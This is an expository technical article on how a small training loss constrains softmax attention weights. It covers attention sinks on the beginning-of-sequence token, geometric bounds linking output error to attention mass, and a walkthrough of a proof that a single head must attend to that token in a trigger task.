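# How a small training loss constrains the attention weights of a softmax attention layer

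## The attention layer, its loss and the beginning-of-sequence token

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The network holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence, and each layer revises these vectors. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. At each position, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can access. The weights in this average are the attention weights, and researchers often read them as a sign of which tokens a model is using.

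Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, without directly targeting the attention weights. A small group of mathematical results shows that, under certain conditions, a model whose loss is low enough must put nearly all of its attention on one particular token. These results depend heavily on the conditions, which concern the exact form of the layer and the exact meaning of "loss".

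### From queries and keys to a weighted average

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the standard form of the layer. The layer multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by one learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and by another to get a key, $k_i = W_K x_i$. The attention score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, so it is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The paper also divides each score by the square root of the key's dimension, because dot products of random vectors with many components tend to be large, and large scores leave softmax with very small gradients. The formulas below absorb this constant into $W_Q$.

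Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The sum stops at position $i$ because of the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so no position may look ahead. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The first position therefore sees only itself and gives itself a weight of exactly 1, whatever the parameters are. (The vocabulary in this literature varies. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, write "attention scores" for the shares that come out of softmax, which are attention weights in the terms used above.)

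What the layer averages are value vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break the computation into three steps: multiply each $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, average the results with the attention weights, and multiply the average by an output matrix $W_O$. Since all of this is linear, the last multiplication can just as well come before the averaging. One matrix $V = W_O W_V$ then does both jobs, the value vector of position $j$ is $v_j = V x_j$, and the output is

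$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1.$$

The main proof in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) starts with the same simplification and also merges $W_Q$ and $W_K$, since the scores depend only on their product. Of the two matrices that remain, one determines the weights and the other determines what each position contributes per unit of weight. Real attention layers run several such computations, called heads, in parallel and add up their outputs.

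A three-token example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the query at position 3 is $(2, 1)$ and the keys and value vectors are as follows.

| Position | Key | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (4, 0) | (0.979, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.180) |

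The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output at position 3 is the sum of the last column, $(0.979, 0.180)$. Different queries and keys would move this point, but only within the triangle whose corners are the three value vectors. No choice of weights gives an output of $(-1, 0)$. With more positions, the triangle becomes the convex hull of the value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

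### A layer with nothing to add

A transformer adds an attention layer's output at each position to the vector already there. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. At many positions a head may have nothing useful to add, so its output should be the zero vector, which leaves the sum unchanged. This is called a no-op, after the processor instruction that does nothing.

Softmax makes it difficult for an attention layer to perform a no-op. Exponentials are always positive, so every visible position gets some weight, and the weights sum to 1 however poorly the query matches the keys. The layer can therefore reduce the weight on one position only by increasing it on another. Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, three scores of −1000 give the same weights as three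 scores of 0, a third each.

In the example, if the target at position 3 is $(0, 0)$, the output misses it by 0.995. Position 1 has a value vector of zero, so weight placed there adds nothing to the output, and raising its score reduces the error. Raising the score from 2 to 7 gives position 1 a weight of 0.9966, leaves 0.0025 and 0.0009 for positions 2 and 3, and reduces the error to 0.010. An error of exactly zero would need an infinite score. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) reports that, because of this, training pushes the softmax inputs higher and higher in heads that approximate a no-op, which causes a practical problem by producing extreme activations elsewhere in the network.

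Value vectors can also cancel. If two positions have value vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, equal weights on them give zero, even though neither vector is zero. But the balance has to hold for every input, which is hard to arrange when the content of the tokens varies freely. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention head to output zero for flagged tokens and to copy the rest. In all the runs they tested, the head learned to direct attention from flagged tokens to one position with a value vector near zero, rather than use cancellation. This is evidence about what training tends to find, but it doesn't rule cancellation out.

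Adding 1 to the denominator of softmax removes the difficulty. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) discusses this variant and points out that it is equivalent to putting an extra token, whose key and value vectors are both zero, at the start of the sequence. If all three scores in the example were −5, the real tokens would get about 2% of the weight between them, and the remaining 98% would go to the extra token, which adds nothing to the output. Ordinary softmax has no such token, so a real token has to take the excess weight.

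### The BOS token and the attention sink

The obvious candidate is the beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS token, a fixed marker that many models place at position 1. Its value vector is the same in every input, because the token is fixed and the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing its vector. Every later position can attend to it, which Xiao and colleagues give as the reason why language models use the first tokens for this role rather than later ones. The causal mask also makes position 1 attend only to itself, so its output is its own value vector, and any constraint that a loss places on that output is directly a constraint on the value vector of BOS.

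In practice, the first token is not always a BOS token. Gu and colleagues describe how training text is usually prepared. A program joins documents end to end, with or without markers at the boundaries, and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can start in the middle of a sentence. The theoretical work mostly assumes a true BOS token at position 1.

An attention sink is a fixed position, usually BOS, that receives most of the attention whatever the content. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that over half the attention in some layers of the language model BERT went to a separator token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) found that 57% went to the first token in GPT-2 small. Xiao and colleagues coined the name in 2023. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies,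 the favourite explanation since then has been that attention weights must sum to one.

Papers differ on how much attention a token must receive to count as a sink. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink when the first token's average weight exceeds 0.3. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) requires a sink to receive at least 40% of a head's total attention mass. Fesser and colleagues define an ε-sink as a position that gets a weight of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from every query in some set, and Ran-Milo's theorem uses the same threshold with arbitrarily small ε. A head that gives BOS a third of its attention can meet Gu and colleagues' threshold while falling far short of Ran-Milo's, so a sink found by measurement may be quite different from one established by proof.

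Nor is a sink the same thing as a no-op. "Sink" describes weights and "no-op" describes an output. If the sink's value vector is large, the head adds roughly the same vector at every position that attends to it, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. For a sink to produce a no-op, its value vector must be small, and they give a bound. Suppose position $s$ has a weight of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other positions can contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, so

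$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

In the example with the raised score, this bounds the length of position 1's value vector by 0.024 (the actual length is zero). The argument works without a causal mask. But it uses the attention weight to bound the value vector, whereas a proof that sinks are necessary has to use the output error to bound the attention weight.

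### What "a small loss" can mean

Write $y_i$ for the target at position $i$ and $L$ for the length of the sequence. Three losses appear in this literature:

- The worst-case loss, $\eta = \sup_x \max_i \|o_i - y_i\|$, is the largest output error over all allowed inputs $x$ and all positions.
- The mean squared loss, $\mathbb{E}_x\big[\tfrac{1}{L}\sum_i \|o_i - y_i\|^2\big]$, is the average squared length of the error.
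- The cross-entropy loss, $-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{correct next token})\big]$, penalises a model for giving the right token a low probability.

Language models train on cross-entropy, which requires converting the attention output into probabilities. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer model in which a prediction matrix multiplies the weighted average, and a second softmax converts the result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. This softmax cannot output an exact 0 or 1 either, so the loss never reaches zero. When the prediction matrix is fixed, it sets a floor below which better attention cannot lower the loss. The useful quantity is then the excess loss, which is the loss minus this floor.

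The proofs depend heavily on whether the loss is an average or a maximum over inputs. If a model is perfect on all but one of 10,000 equally likely inputs, and its output on that one is off by 1 at every position, its mean squared loss is 0.0001 and its worst-case loss is 1. A bound on the average loss allows arbitrary attention weights on rare inputs, which a bound on the worst-case loss rules out.

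A bound on the training loss is weaker still, because the training loss averages over a finite sample and doesn't measure the error on other inputs. Ran-Milo's theorem assumes a bound on the worst-case loss over every input the task allows. In the accompanying experiments, the models were trained on squared error in batches of 128 examples, and training stopped once the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. Passing that check makes a small worst-case loss plausible but doesn't prove it.

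Extending the result from the sample to new inputs requires a further argument. Wu and colleagues give one for their model, which has no position information, so the difference between two tokens' scores for a given query does not depend on the rest of the context. If the model learns to score token A above token B in one context, and B above C in another context with the same query, then A outscores C in any new context with that query. Their guarantee covers only unseen contexts where the necessary comparisons follow from such chains.

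### What the loss alone can settle

Wu and colleagues prove that attention concentrates on the correct token when the Muon optimiser trains their model from zero in two separate phases, so their result depends on how the model is trained. Ran-Milo's result applies to every setting of the parameters with a low enough worst-case loss, whether Muon found it, the more common optimiser Adam found it, or someone chose it by hand. Proofs of this second kind show what a small loss implies about the attention weights when nothing else is known about the training.

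A small loss alone does little to constrain the attention weights, because the loss depends only on the outputs, which combine the weights with the value vectors. In the three-token example, if the value vectors of positions 2 and 3 are zero, the output is zero for every choice of weights, so the layer performs the no-op perfectly wherever the attention goes. A proof about the weights therefore needs a further requirement on the layer that keeps those value vectors away from zero. Ran-Milo's task includes one, since the same layer must also return, at one marked position, the average of the earlier tokens.

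## From output error to attention weight: the basic bound

Suppose for now that the value vectors are fixed. A short geometric argument then shows that a small output error limits the attention weights, and the longer proofs contain this argument in some form. It applies to one position in one input, so we drop the index $i$.

Take a target $y$ and an output $o$ with $\|o - y\| \le \varepsilon$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is an output error, not the threshold in the definition of an ε-sink.) Sort the visible positions into two groups. A matching position has a value vector within a distance $\rho$ of the target, and every other position is a distractor. Write $m$ for the attention mass on the distractors. Write $g$ for the separation, which is the distance from the target to the nearest weighted average of the distractors' value vectors. Then

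$$m \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{g + \rho}.$$

A token's group depends on the target, so it can change from one position to another. For example, a BOS token with a tiny value vector is a match when the target is zero and a distractor when the layer should copy another token. In the three-token example with value vectors $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$, a target of $(4,0)$ makes position 2 the only match. The nearest weighted average of the other two value vectors is $(0,0)$, at a distance of 4, so if the output error is 0.1, positions 1 and 3 together receive at most 0.1/4 = 2.5% of the attention.

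### The proof

Let $a$ be the weighted average of the matching positions' value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1, and let $b$ be the same for the distractors. The output is a mixture of the two:

$$o = (1-m)\,a + m\,b.$$

Subtract the target from both sides and rearrange:

$$m\,(b - y) = (o - y) - (1-m)(a - y).$$

Now compare lengths. On the left, $b$ is a weighted average of the distractors' value vectors, so it lies at least $g$ from the target and the left side has length at least $mg$. On the right, $o - y$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. The vector $a - y$ has length at most $\rho$, because an average of points within $\rho$ of the target is also within $\rho$ of it. The triangle inequality gives

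$$m g \le \varepsilon + (1-m)\rho,$$

and collecting the terms in $m$ gives the bound. (If one of the groups has no weight, its average is undefined, but the inequality still holds.)

The proof uses only the facts that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so it also holds for any other rule that turns scores into such weights. Because the weights sum to 1, an upper limit of $m$ on the distractors' total weight means that the matching positions must receive at least $1 - m$. Without the sum constraint, a layer with a target of zero could give almost no weight to the distractors and none to BOS.

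### A worked example

Suppose the target is $(0,0)$, BOS has the value vector $(0.01, 0)$, and two distractors have the value vectors $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. Then $\rho = 0.01$. The weighted averages of the distractors' value vectors form the line segment between them, whose nearest point to the target is $(1,0)$, so $g = 1$. If the output error is at most 0.02, the distractor mass is at most $0.03/1.01$, or about 0.03, so BOS gets at least 97% of the attention.

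In this case, solving for the weights directly gives a distractor mass of at most 0.0101, well below the bound of 0.0297, because BOS pulls the output in the same direction as the distractors. The bound doesn't use that fact, since $\rho$ measures only how far the BOS value vector is from the target. If the BOS value vector were at $(-0.01, 0)$ instead, it would partly offset the distractors, and their mass could reach 0.0297. The formula therefore can't be improved using only $\varepsilon$, $\rho$ and $g$.

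Changing the distractors changes the result a great deal, even when the lengths of their value vectors barely change. The BOS token and the error are the same in every row.

| Distractors' value vectors | Distance from target to nearer one | Separation $g$ | Bound on distractor mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) | 1.12 | 1 | 0.030 |
| (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.059 |
| (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.273 |
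| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | none |

In the last row the formula gives a bound of 3, which doesn't restrict a number that can't exceed 1. The bound should be this loose, because these two value vectors cancel when they get equal weight, however little attention BOS gets. The definition of separation uses weighted averages instead of individual value vectors to account for this cancellation.

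The bound also depends on how we sort the positions into groups. If we add a fourth position with the value vector $(0.1, 0)$ to the first row and count it as a match, $\rho$ rises to 0.1 and the two distant positions get at most 11% of the attention. If we count it as a distractor instead, $g$ falls to 0.1 and the three positions together get at most 27%. Both bounds hold, and which is more useful depends on whether we want to limit the attention on the two distant positions or on all three.

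Finally, $m$ is the total weight on the distractors, so it can be large even when the weight on each one is small. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) describes how attention becomes diluted when many positions have nearly equal scores, with the weight on each falling roughly in inverse proportion to their number. A thousand distractors with a weight of 0.0003 each would hardly show up on a plot of the attention weights, but their total mass is 0.3, ten times what the first row allows.

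### How to check the separation

With two distractors, the separation is easy to see from a drawing. With thousands, in a space of thousands of dimensions, it helps to look for a single direction in which all of them lie on the same side of the target. If some unit vector $u$ satisfies

$$u \cdot (v_j - y) \ge c \quad \text{for every distractor } j,$$

then every weighted average of the $v_j$ satisfies it too, and $g \ge c$. In the first row of the table, $u = (1,0)$ works with $c = 1$. The converse also holds: if $g$ is positive, the direction from the target to the nearest average satisfies the condition with $c = g$. In other words, a positive separation means that the distractors' value vectors lie strictly on one side of some plane through the target.

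Súkeník and colleagues use this device in their proof of Ran-Milo's result for the trigger task. Every token after BOS has a 1 in exactly one of two indicator coordinates, one for the trigger token at the marked position and one for ordinary tokens. Let $h$ be the vector with a 1 in both of these coordinates and 0 elsewhere. Its dot product with every such token vector is exactly 1 and its length is $\sqrt{2}$, so any weighted average of these vectors has length at least $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, regardless of the tokens' content.

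That is a statement about token vectors, and the bound needs value vectors. Suppose that $V$ multiplies the length of every vector in the span of these tokens by at least some $\mu > 0$. Then the separation from a target of zero is at least $\mu/\sqrt{2}$. With a worst-case loss of $\eta$, the output error and the length of the BOS value vector are both at most $\eta$, and the attention mass outside BOS is at most

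$$\frac{2\eta}{\mu/\sqrt{2}} = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\eta}{\mu}.$$

For $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$ this is 2.8%. Everything then depends on whether $\mu$ is really bounded away from zero.

There is some evidence that token vectors in real models also lie on one side of a plane. Súkeník and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between BOS and the other 256 tokens at the input to the attention layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B. Across 50 sequences from four datasets, it never rose above zero in the middle layers. So the other token vectors all point away from BOS to some degree, which makes exact cancellation harder. But the sign of the cosine doesn't show how large the separation is, and a value matrix that shrinks the relevant direction could make the separation very small.

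### From small mass to small error

The converse, that a small distractor mass implies a small error, needs no separation. It comes up in work on faster text generation, where a model reads only some of the earlier tokens. Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso (2026), in *EntmaxKV*, ask how much this changes the output. If no value vector is longer than $B$, then removing a set of positions with total weight $\delta$ and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 moves the output by at most $2B\delta$.

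The proof counts changes in weight. The removed positions lose $\delta$ between them and the others gain $\delta$, so the absolute changes add up to $2\delta$. Each unit of change moves the output by at most $B$. To apply this here, remove the distractors. What remains is the average $a$ of the matching value vectors, which is within $\rho$ of the target, so

$$\|o - y\| \le \rho + 2Bm.$$

Duarte and colleagues show that the constant 2 in the bound cannot be smaller. Suppose one token has value vector $Bu$ and weight $1-\delta$, and another has value vector $-Bu$ and weight $\delta$, where $u$ has length 1. The output is $(1-2\delta)Bu$, and removing the second token moves it by exactly $2B\delta$, to $Bu$.

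However, that is the worst case for value vectors about which nothing but their length is known. An exact formula is available from the decomposition in the proof above. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, derive it for a layer that keeps only its $k$ highest-scoring positions, but the algebra is the same for any division into two groups:

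$$o - a = m\,(b - a).$$

The output moves by the removed mass $m$ times the distance between the two groups' averages. That distance is at most $D$, the largest distance between a matching value vector and a distractor value vector, so the error is at most $\rho + mD$.

This version is often much tighter. In the first row of the table, where the distractor mass is 0.03, the version with $B$ bounds the error by 0.077 and the version with $D$ bounds it by 0.043. The largest error any split of the mass produces is 0.042. The difference between the two bounds grows if all the value vectors share a large common component. Adding $(100, 0)$ to every value vector and to the target leaves all errors and distances unchanged but raises $2Bm$ to about 6.

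The two directions fit together most neatly when the matching value vectors equal the target exactly, so that $\rho = 0$. If $G$ is the distance from the target to the farthest distractor value vector, then

$$m g \le \|o - y\| \le m G.$$

With the distractors $(1, \pm 0.5)$ and a BOS value vector of zero, the error is between 1 and 1.12 times the distractor mass, so either quantity determines the other to within 12%. With the distractors $(\pm 1, 0)$, the error is between 0 and 1 times the mass. A small mass still guarantees a small error, but the error can also be small when the mass is large.

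Measurements on a trained model fall between these extremes. Duarte and colleagues recorded the queries, keys and values of a softmax language model with a billion parameters on long-context tasks, then compared the full attention output with the output from a subset of the tokens. With 16,000 tokens of context, keeping only the tenth that looked most relevant dropped 24% of the attention mass on average and changed the output vector by 17% of its length. Keeping half dropped 11% and changed the output by 6%. If the full output is the target, the layer that keeps half the tokens comes within 6% of it, although its weights differ by 11% in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in weight), which Tzachristas and colleagues show is equal to the dropped mass. These figures are averages over many heads and inputs, so they don't give a constant that holds for any one head,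 but they are a reason not to read an output error directly as an attention mass.

### Targets that average several positions

The basic bound limits only a total, not how the layer divides its attention among the matching positions. When those positions all have the same value vector, no bound could determine the division. But when a task requires an average of several different value vectors, the individual weights can sometimes be inferred from the output.

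Let $U$ be the matrix whose columns are the value vectors of the visible positions. (This is not $V$, which turns token vectors into value vectors.) Write $\alpha$ for the list of attention weights and $\beta$ for the list of wanted weights, for example a third on each of three positions and zero elsewhere. The output is $U\alpha$. If the target is $U\beta$, the error is

$$o - y = U(\alpha - \beta).$$

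Both lists sum to 1, so the entries of $\alpha - \beta$ sum to zero. Define $\sigma$ as the smallest factor by which $U$ stretches any such list:

$$\sigma = \min_{z \ne 0,\ \sum_j z_j = 0} \frac{\|Uz\|}{\|z\|}.$$

Then $\sigma\|\alpha - \beta\| \le \|o - y\| \le \varepsilon$, and therefore

$$\|\alpha - \beta\| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

No single weight can differ from its intended value by more than this bound. If the target is within $\rho$ of $U\beta$ rather than equal to it, the numerator of the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \rho$.

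The restriction to lists that sum to zero matters when a BOS token has a value vector of zero. In the three-token example, $U$ sends the list $(1, 0, 0)$ to zero, so its smallest stretch over all lists is 0, and a bound based on this value would be useless. But $(1,0,0)$ can't be the difference between two sets of attention weights. Over lists that sum to zero, the smallest stretch is 1.36. If the target is $(2,1)$, the average of the value vectors at positions 2 and 3, and the output error is at most 0.05, the weights must be within 0.037 of $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$. The weights $(0.028, 0.496, 0.476)$ reach this limit.

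This conclusion is stronger than the basic bound but requires stronger assumptions. For $\sigma$ to be positive, the value vectors must be affinely independent, which means that three form a triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and so on. If two positions share a value vector, weight can move from one to the other without changing the output, and $\sigma = 0$. At most $d + 1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can be affinely independent, so $\sigma$ is always zero when more than $d + 1$ positions are visible. The basic bound works for any number of distractors, as long as they all stay on one side of the target.

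The argument also assumes that the target is an average of the value vectors. In the trigger task, the target is an average of the token vectors, which is the same only if $V$ leaves the token vectors unchanged. Suppose instead that $V$ doubles every token vector except BOS, which it sends to zero. At a given marked position, the layer could put half its attention on BOS and divide the other half equally among the other tokens. The output would be the same as if $V$ left the token vectors unchanged and the layer divided all its attention equally among the tokens other than BOS. The target therefore constrains the weights and $V$ together, even though it appears to specify the weights directly.

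### Value vectors can shrink

So far the value vectors have been fixed, but training adjusts $V$ along with the queries and keys. If we multiply all the value vectors in the first row of the table by 0.01, the separation falls to 0.01. For the same output error of 0.02, the formula then gives about 2, which no longer restricts the weights. The weights are in fact completely free, because the output is at most 0.011 long wherever the attention goes, and that is well within the allowed error.

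Ran-Milo meets the same problem in the simplest possible input, which has BOS at position 1 and an ordinary token $x$ at position 2. The target is zero at both positions. If the worst-case loss is $\eta$, the BOS value vector has length at most $\eta$, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\alpha_{22}\,\|Vx\| \le 2\eta.$$

This limits a product, so either factor can be the small one. Suppose $\eta = 0.01$. If $Vx$ has length 1, position 2 can give itself at most 2% of its attention. If $Vx$ has length 0.1, the limit is 20%, and at a length of 0.02 or less there is no limit at all. (The basic bound is slightly tighter, because it also counts the attention that BOS loses, but it fails in the same way.)

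For a layer whose target is always zero, $V = 0$ is also the easiest solution. Training often adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, as Súkeník and colleagues assume, and $V = 0$ minimises this penalty too.

The bound needs the distractors' value vectors to be far from the target, and an accurate output at one position doesn't guarantee this, even when the target is non-zero. The output is never longer than the longest value vector, so a target of length 1 forces at least one value vector to have length at least $1 - \varepsilon$, but that vector may belong to a matching position. If the target were the same vector in every input, $V$ could send every token close to it, and the separation would vanish just as it does when everything shrinks to zero.

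A proof that starts from the loss must therefore get the separation from another part of the task, such as the marked position in the trigger task.

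## A proof that the layer must attend to the first token

In the trigger task, the layer must output the average of the tokens so far at one marked position and zero everywhere else. Having to output the average keeps the value vectors from shrinking. Ran-Milo proves that a softmax layer can then output zero at the other positions only by attending to BOS, the first token.

### The trigger task

An input is a sequence of $L \ge 4$ vectors with $n \ge 5$ coordinates each. The first three coordinates mark the token's type, and the others hold its content.

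- BOS is at position 1. It has a 1 in coordinate 1 and zeros everywhere else.
- The trigger token appears once, at a position $j$ that is equally likely to be any of $2, \dots, L$. It has a 1 in coordinate 2.
- Ordinary tokens fill the remaining positions. They have a 1 in coordinate 3.

The content coordinates of the trigger and the ordinary tokens are independent random draws from one continuous distribution, whose probability density has a finite maximum. The target is

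$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k, \qquad y_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \ne j.$$

The average includes the trigger token but leaves out BOS, which carries no information about the input. Here is an example with $L = 4$, $n = 5$ and the trigger at position 3.

| Position | Token | Vector | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | zero |
| 2 | ordinary | (0, 0, 1, 0.6, −0.2) | zero |
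| 3 | trigger | (0, 1, 0, 0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |
| 4 | ordinary | (0, 0, 1, −0.5, 0.1) | zero |

Any three orthogonal vectors could replace the three indicator coordinates. Ran-Milo modelled the task on heads in pretrained language models that gather context at one kind of token and attend to BOS at all other tokens.

The model is a single softmax head. Its scores are $s_{ik} = x_i^\top B x_k$ for one learned matrix $B$, and its output is the weighted average of the value vectors $V x_k$, with nothing added before or after. The loss $\eta$ is the worst-case loss.

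Here $e_k$ is the vector with a 1 in coordinate $k$ and zeros elsewhere, so BOS is $e_1$. In one good solution, the matrix $V$ erases coordinate 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, and $B = c\,(e_3 - e_2)e_1^\top$ for a large number $c$. An ordinary token then gives BOS a score of $c$, the trigger gives BOS a score of $-c$, and both give everything else a score of 0. With $c = 10$, the ordinary tokens in the example give BOS more than 99.9% of their attention, the trigger divides its attention almost equally between positions 2 and 3, and the largest error is about 0.0001.

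If the content is bounded, raising $c$ makes the worst-case loss as small as we like. With normally distributed content, no choice of parameters gives a finite worst-case loss, so the theorem is vacuously true. To see why, take a token with content $u$ at position 2, and let the gap be its score for itself minus its score for BOS. For the worst-case loss to be finite, the gap must fall without limit as $|u|$ grows if the token is ordinary, and must not do so if it is the trigger. But when we add the gaps for $u$ and $-u$, the terms linear in $u$ cancel. The sums for the two kinds of token then differ only by a constant, so either both fall without limit or neither does.

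### What the theorem states

Theorem 1 can be put as follows. Choose any $\varepsilon > 0$, any $\delta > 0$, a length $L$, a dimension $n$ and a bounded density for the content. Then some $\eta > 0$ exists such that every single-layer softmax model with a worst-case loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at all positions } i \ne j \text{ at once}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random input.

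Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of attention that may go to positions other than BOS, and $\delta$ is the share of inputs that may be exceptions. The threshold $\eta$ depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, $L$, $n$ and the density, but the same threshold works for every setting of the model's parameters. The theorem doesn't specify how small $\eta$ must be, and it places no limit on the attention weights at the trigger position.

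The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the theorem is false for some $\varepsilon_0$ and $\delta_0$. Then there is a sequence of models whose losses shrink to zero, but each model, at some non-trigger position, puts at least $\varepsilon_0$ of its attention on tokens other than BOS for at least a fraction $\delta_0$ of inputs. Ran-Milo first rules this out for positions before the trigger.

### From long inputs to two or three tokens

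The output at position 1 is the BOS value vector $V e_1$ and the target there is zero, so

$$\|V e_1\| \le \eta.$$

The next step uses the fact that adding a key while the query stays the same lowers the softmax weight on every existing key. Each existing key's numerator is unchanged, but the denominator gains a positive term. In the three-token example at the start, position 3's attention weight on itself was 0.090, and it would have been 0.269 without position 1.

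Now take an ordinary token $x$ deep inside a long sequence, and suppose it gives itself a weight of $\alpha$. Delete everything except BOS and $x$. The two remaining scores are the same as before, so in the shorter input $x$ gives itself at least $\alpha$. The shorter input is also the start of an allowed sequence, since any ordinary token may stand at position 2, and the target there is zero. This is the two-token input discussed earlier, in which the weight on $x$ times the length of $Vx$ is at most $2\eta$. The same limit then holds in the long sequence:

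$$\alpha_{ii}\,\|V x_i\| \le 2\eta \quad \text{for every ordinary token } x_i.$$

A similar reduction works when an ordinary token at position $h$ attends to an earlier ordinary token at position $i$. This time keep BOS and both tokens, which gives an input of length three with a target of zero at the end. The output and the BOS term have length at most $\eta$ each, and the last token's contribution to its own output has length at most $2\eta$ by the previous step. What remains is

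$$\alpha_{hi}\,\|V x_i\| \le \eta + \eta + 2\eta = 4\eta.$$

This is where the condition $L \ge 4$ comes from, because the trigger must be able to come after two ordinary tokens.

Neither limit depends on the length of the original sequence. If an ordinary token receives a weight of at least $\gamma$ from any ordinary position, its value vector has length at most $4\eta/\gamma$. For example, when $\eta = 0.001$, an ordinary token that receives 10% of the attention from an ordinary position has a value vector no longer than 0.04.

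The models assumed for contradiction give at least $\varepsilon_0$ of their attention to tokens other than BOS. There are fewer than $L$ such tokens, so one of them must get at least $\varepsilon_0/L$. Its position can vary across inputs and models, but there are finitely many positions, so some combination of positions must recur in infinitely many of the models with at least a fixed probability. Ran-Milo uses the smaller weight $\gamma = \varepsilon_0/L^2$. Since $\gamma$ stays fixed while $\eta$ shrinks, $V$ must map a set of ordinary tokens almost to zero, and the probability of this set does not shrink with the loss.

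### Two tokens the layer cannot tell apart

At the trigger position, the layer's output must depend on those tokens, so Ran-Milo looks for two of them that are identical except in one content coordinate. If the density never exceeds $M$, then for any content coordinate, a set of tokens with probability $p$ contains two that differ only in that coordinate, by at least $p/(2M)$. For content drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, $M$ is 1/2 and the difference is at least $p$.

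Call the two tokens $z$ and $z'$, and put each of them in front of the same trigger token $t$. The targets at position 3 are $\tfrac12(z+t)$ and $\tfrac12(z'+t)$, which differ by half the difference between $z$ and $z'$. The output for $z$ is

$$o_3 = \alpha_{31} V e_1 + \alpha_{32} V z + \alpha_{33} V t.$$

The first two terms together have length at most $(1 + 4/\gamma)\eta$, and the same is true for $z'$. Only the third term can be large. Its weight may change when we swap $z$ for $z'$, because the trigger shares the softmax with whichever one is present, but it points along $Vt$ in both cases. Both outputs therefore lie close to a single line through zero. Both targets have a third coordinate of 1/2, and a line through zero contains at most one point with that third coordinate, so the layer can come close to one target but not both.

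For instance, let $z$ and $z'$ be $(0,0,1,\pm 0.5,0)$ and let $t$ be $(0,1,0,0,0)$. The targets are $(0, 0.5, 0.5, \pm 0.25, 0)$. If $V$ sends BOS, $z$ and $z'$ to zero, then the layer misses at least one target by 0.25 or more, whatever $Vt$ is and however the layer attends.

The full proof measures the failure by removing the component along $Vt$ from both outputs and both targets. What is left of the two outputs differs by at most $(2 + 8/\gamma)\eta$. The targets might also lose most of their difference, if $Vt$ happened to point along the coordinate in which $z$ and $z'$ differ. But $Vt$ can't point along two coordinates at once. Of any two content coordinates, at least one keeps a fraction $1/\sqrt2$ of its length, and Ran-Milo picks $z$ and $z'$ to differ in that one. This explains why the theorem requires $n \ge 5$. Allowing an error of $\eta$ for each output gives

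$$\frac{|z_m - z'_m|}{2\sqrt2} \le \Big(4 + \frac{8}{\gamma}\Big)\eta,$$

where $m$ is the coordinate in which the tokens differ. The left side has a fixed lower bound and the right side goes to zero, which is the contradiction.

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the right side is 0.084, so the two tokens can differ by at most 0.24. If content is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, $V$ can therefore nearly erase at most 24% of ordinary tokens. A smaller loss lowers this bound, but never to zero under this argument, so the theorem allows a share $\delta$ of exceptions.

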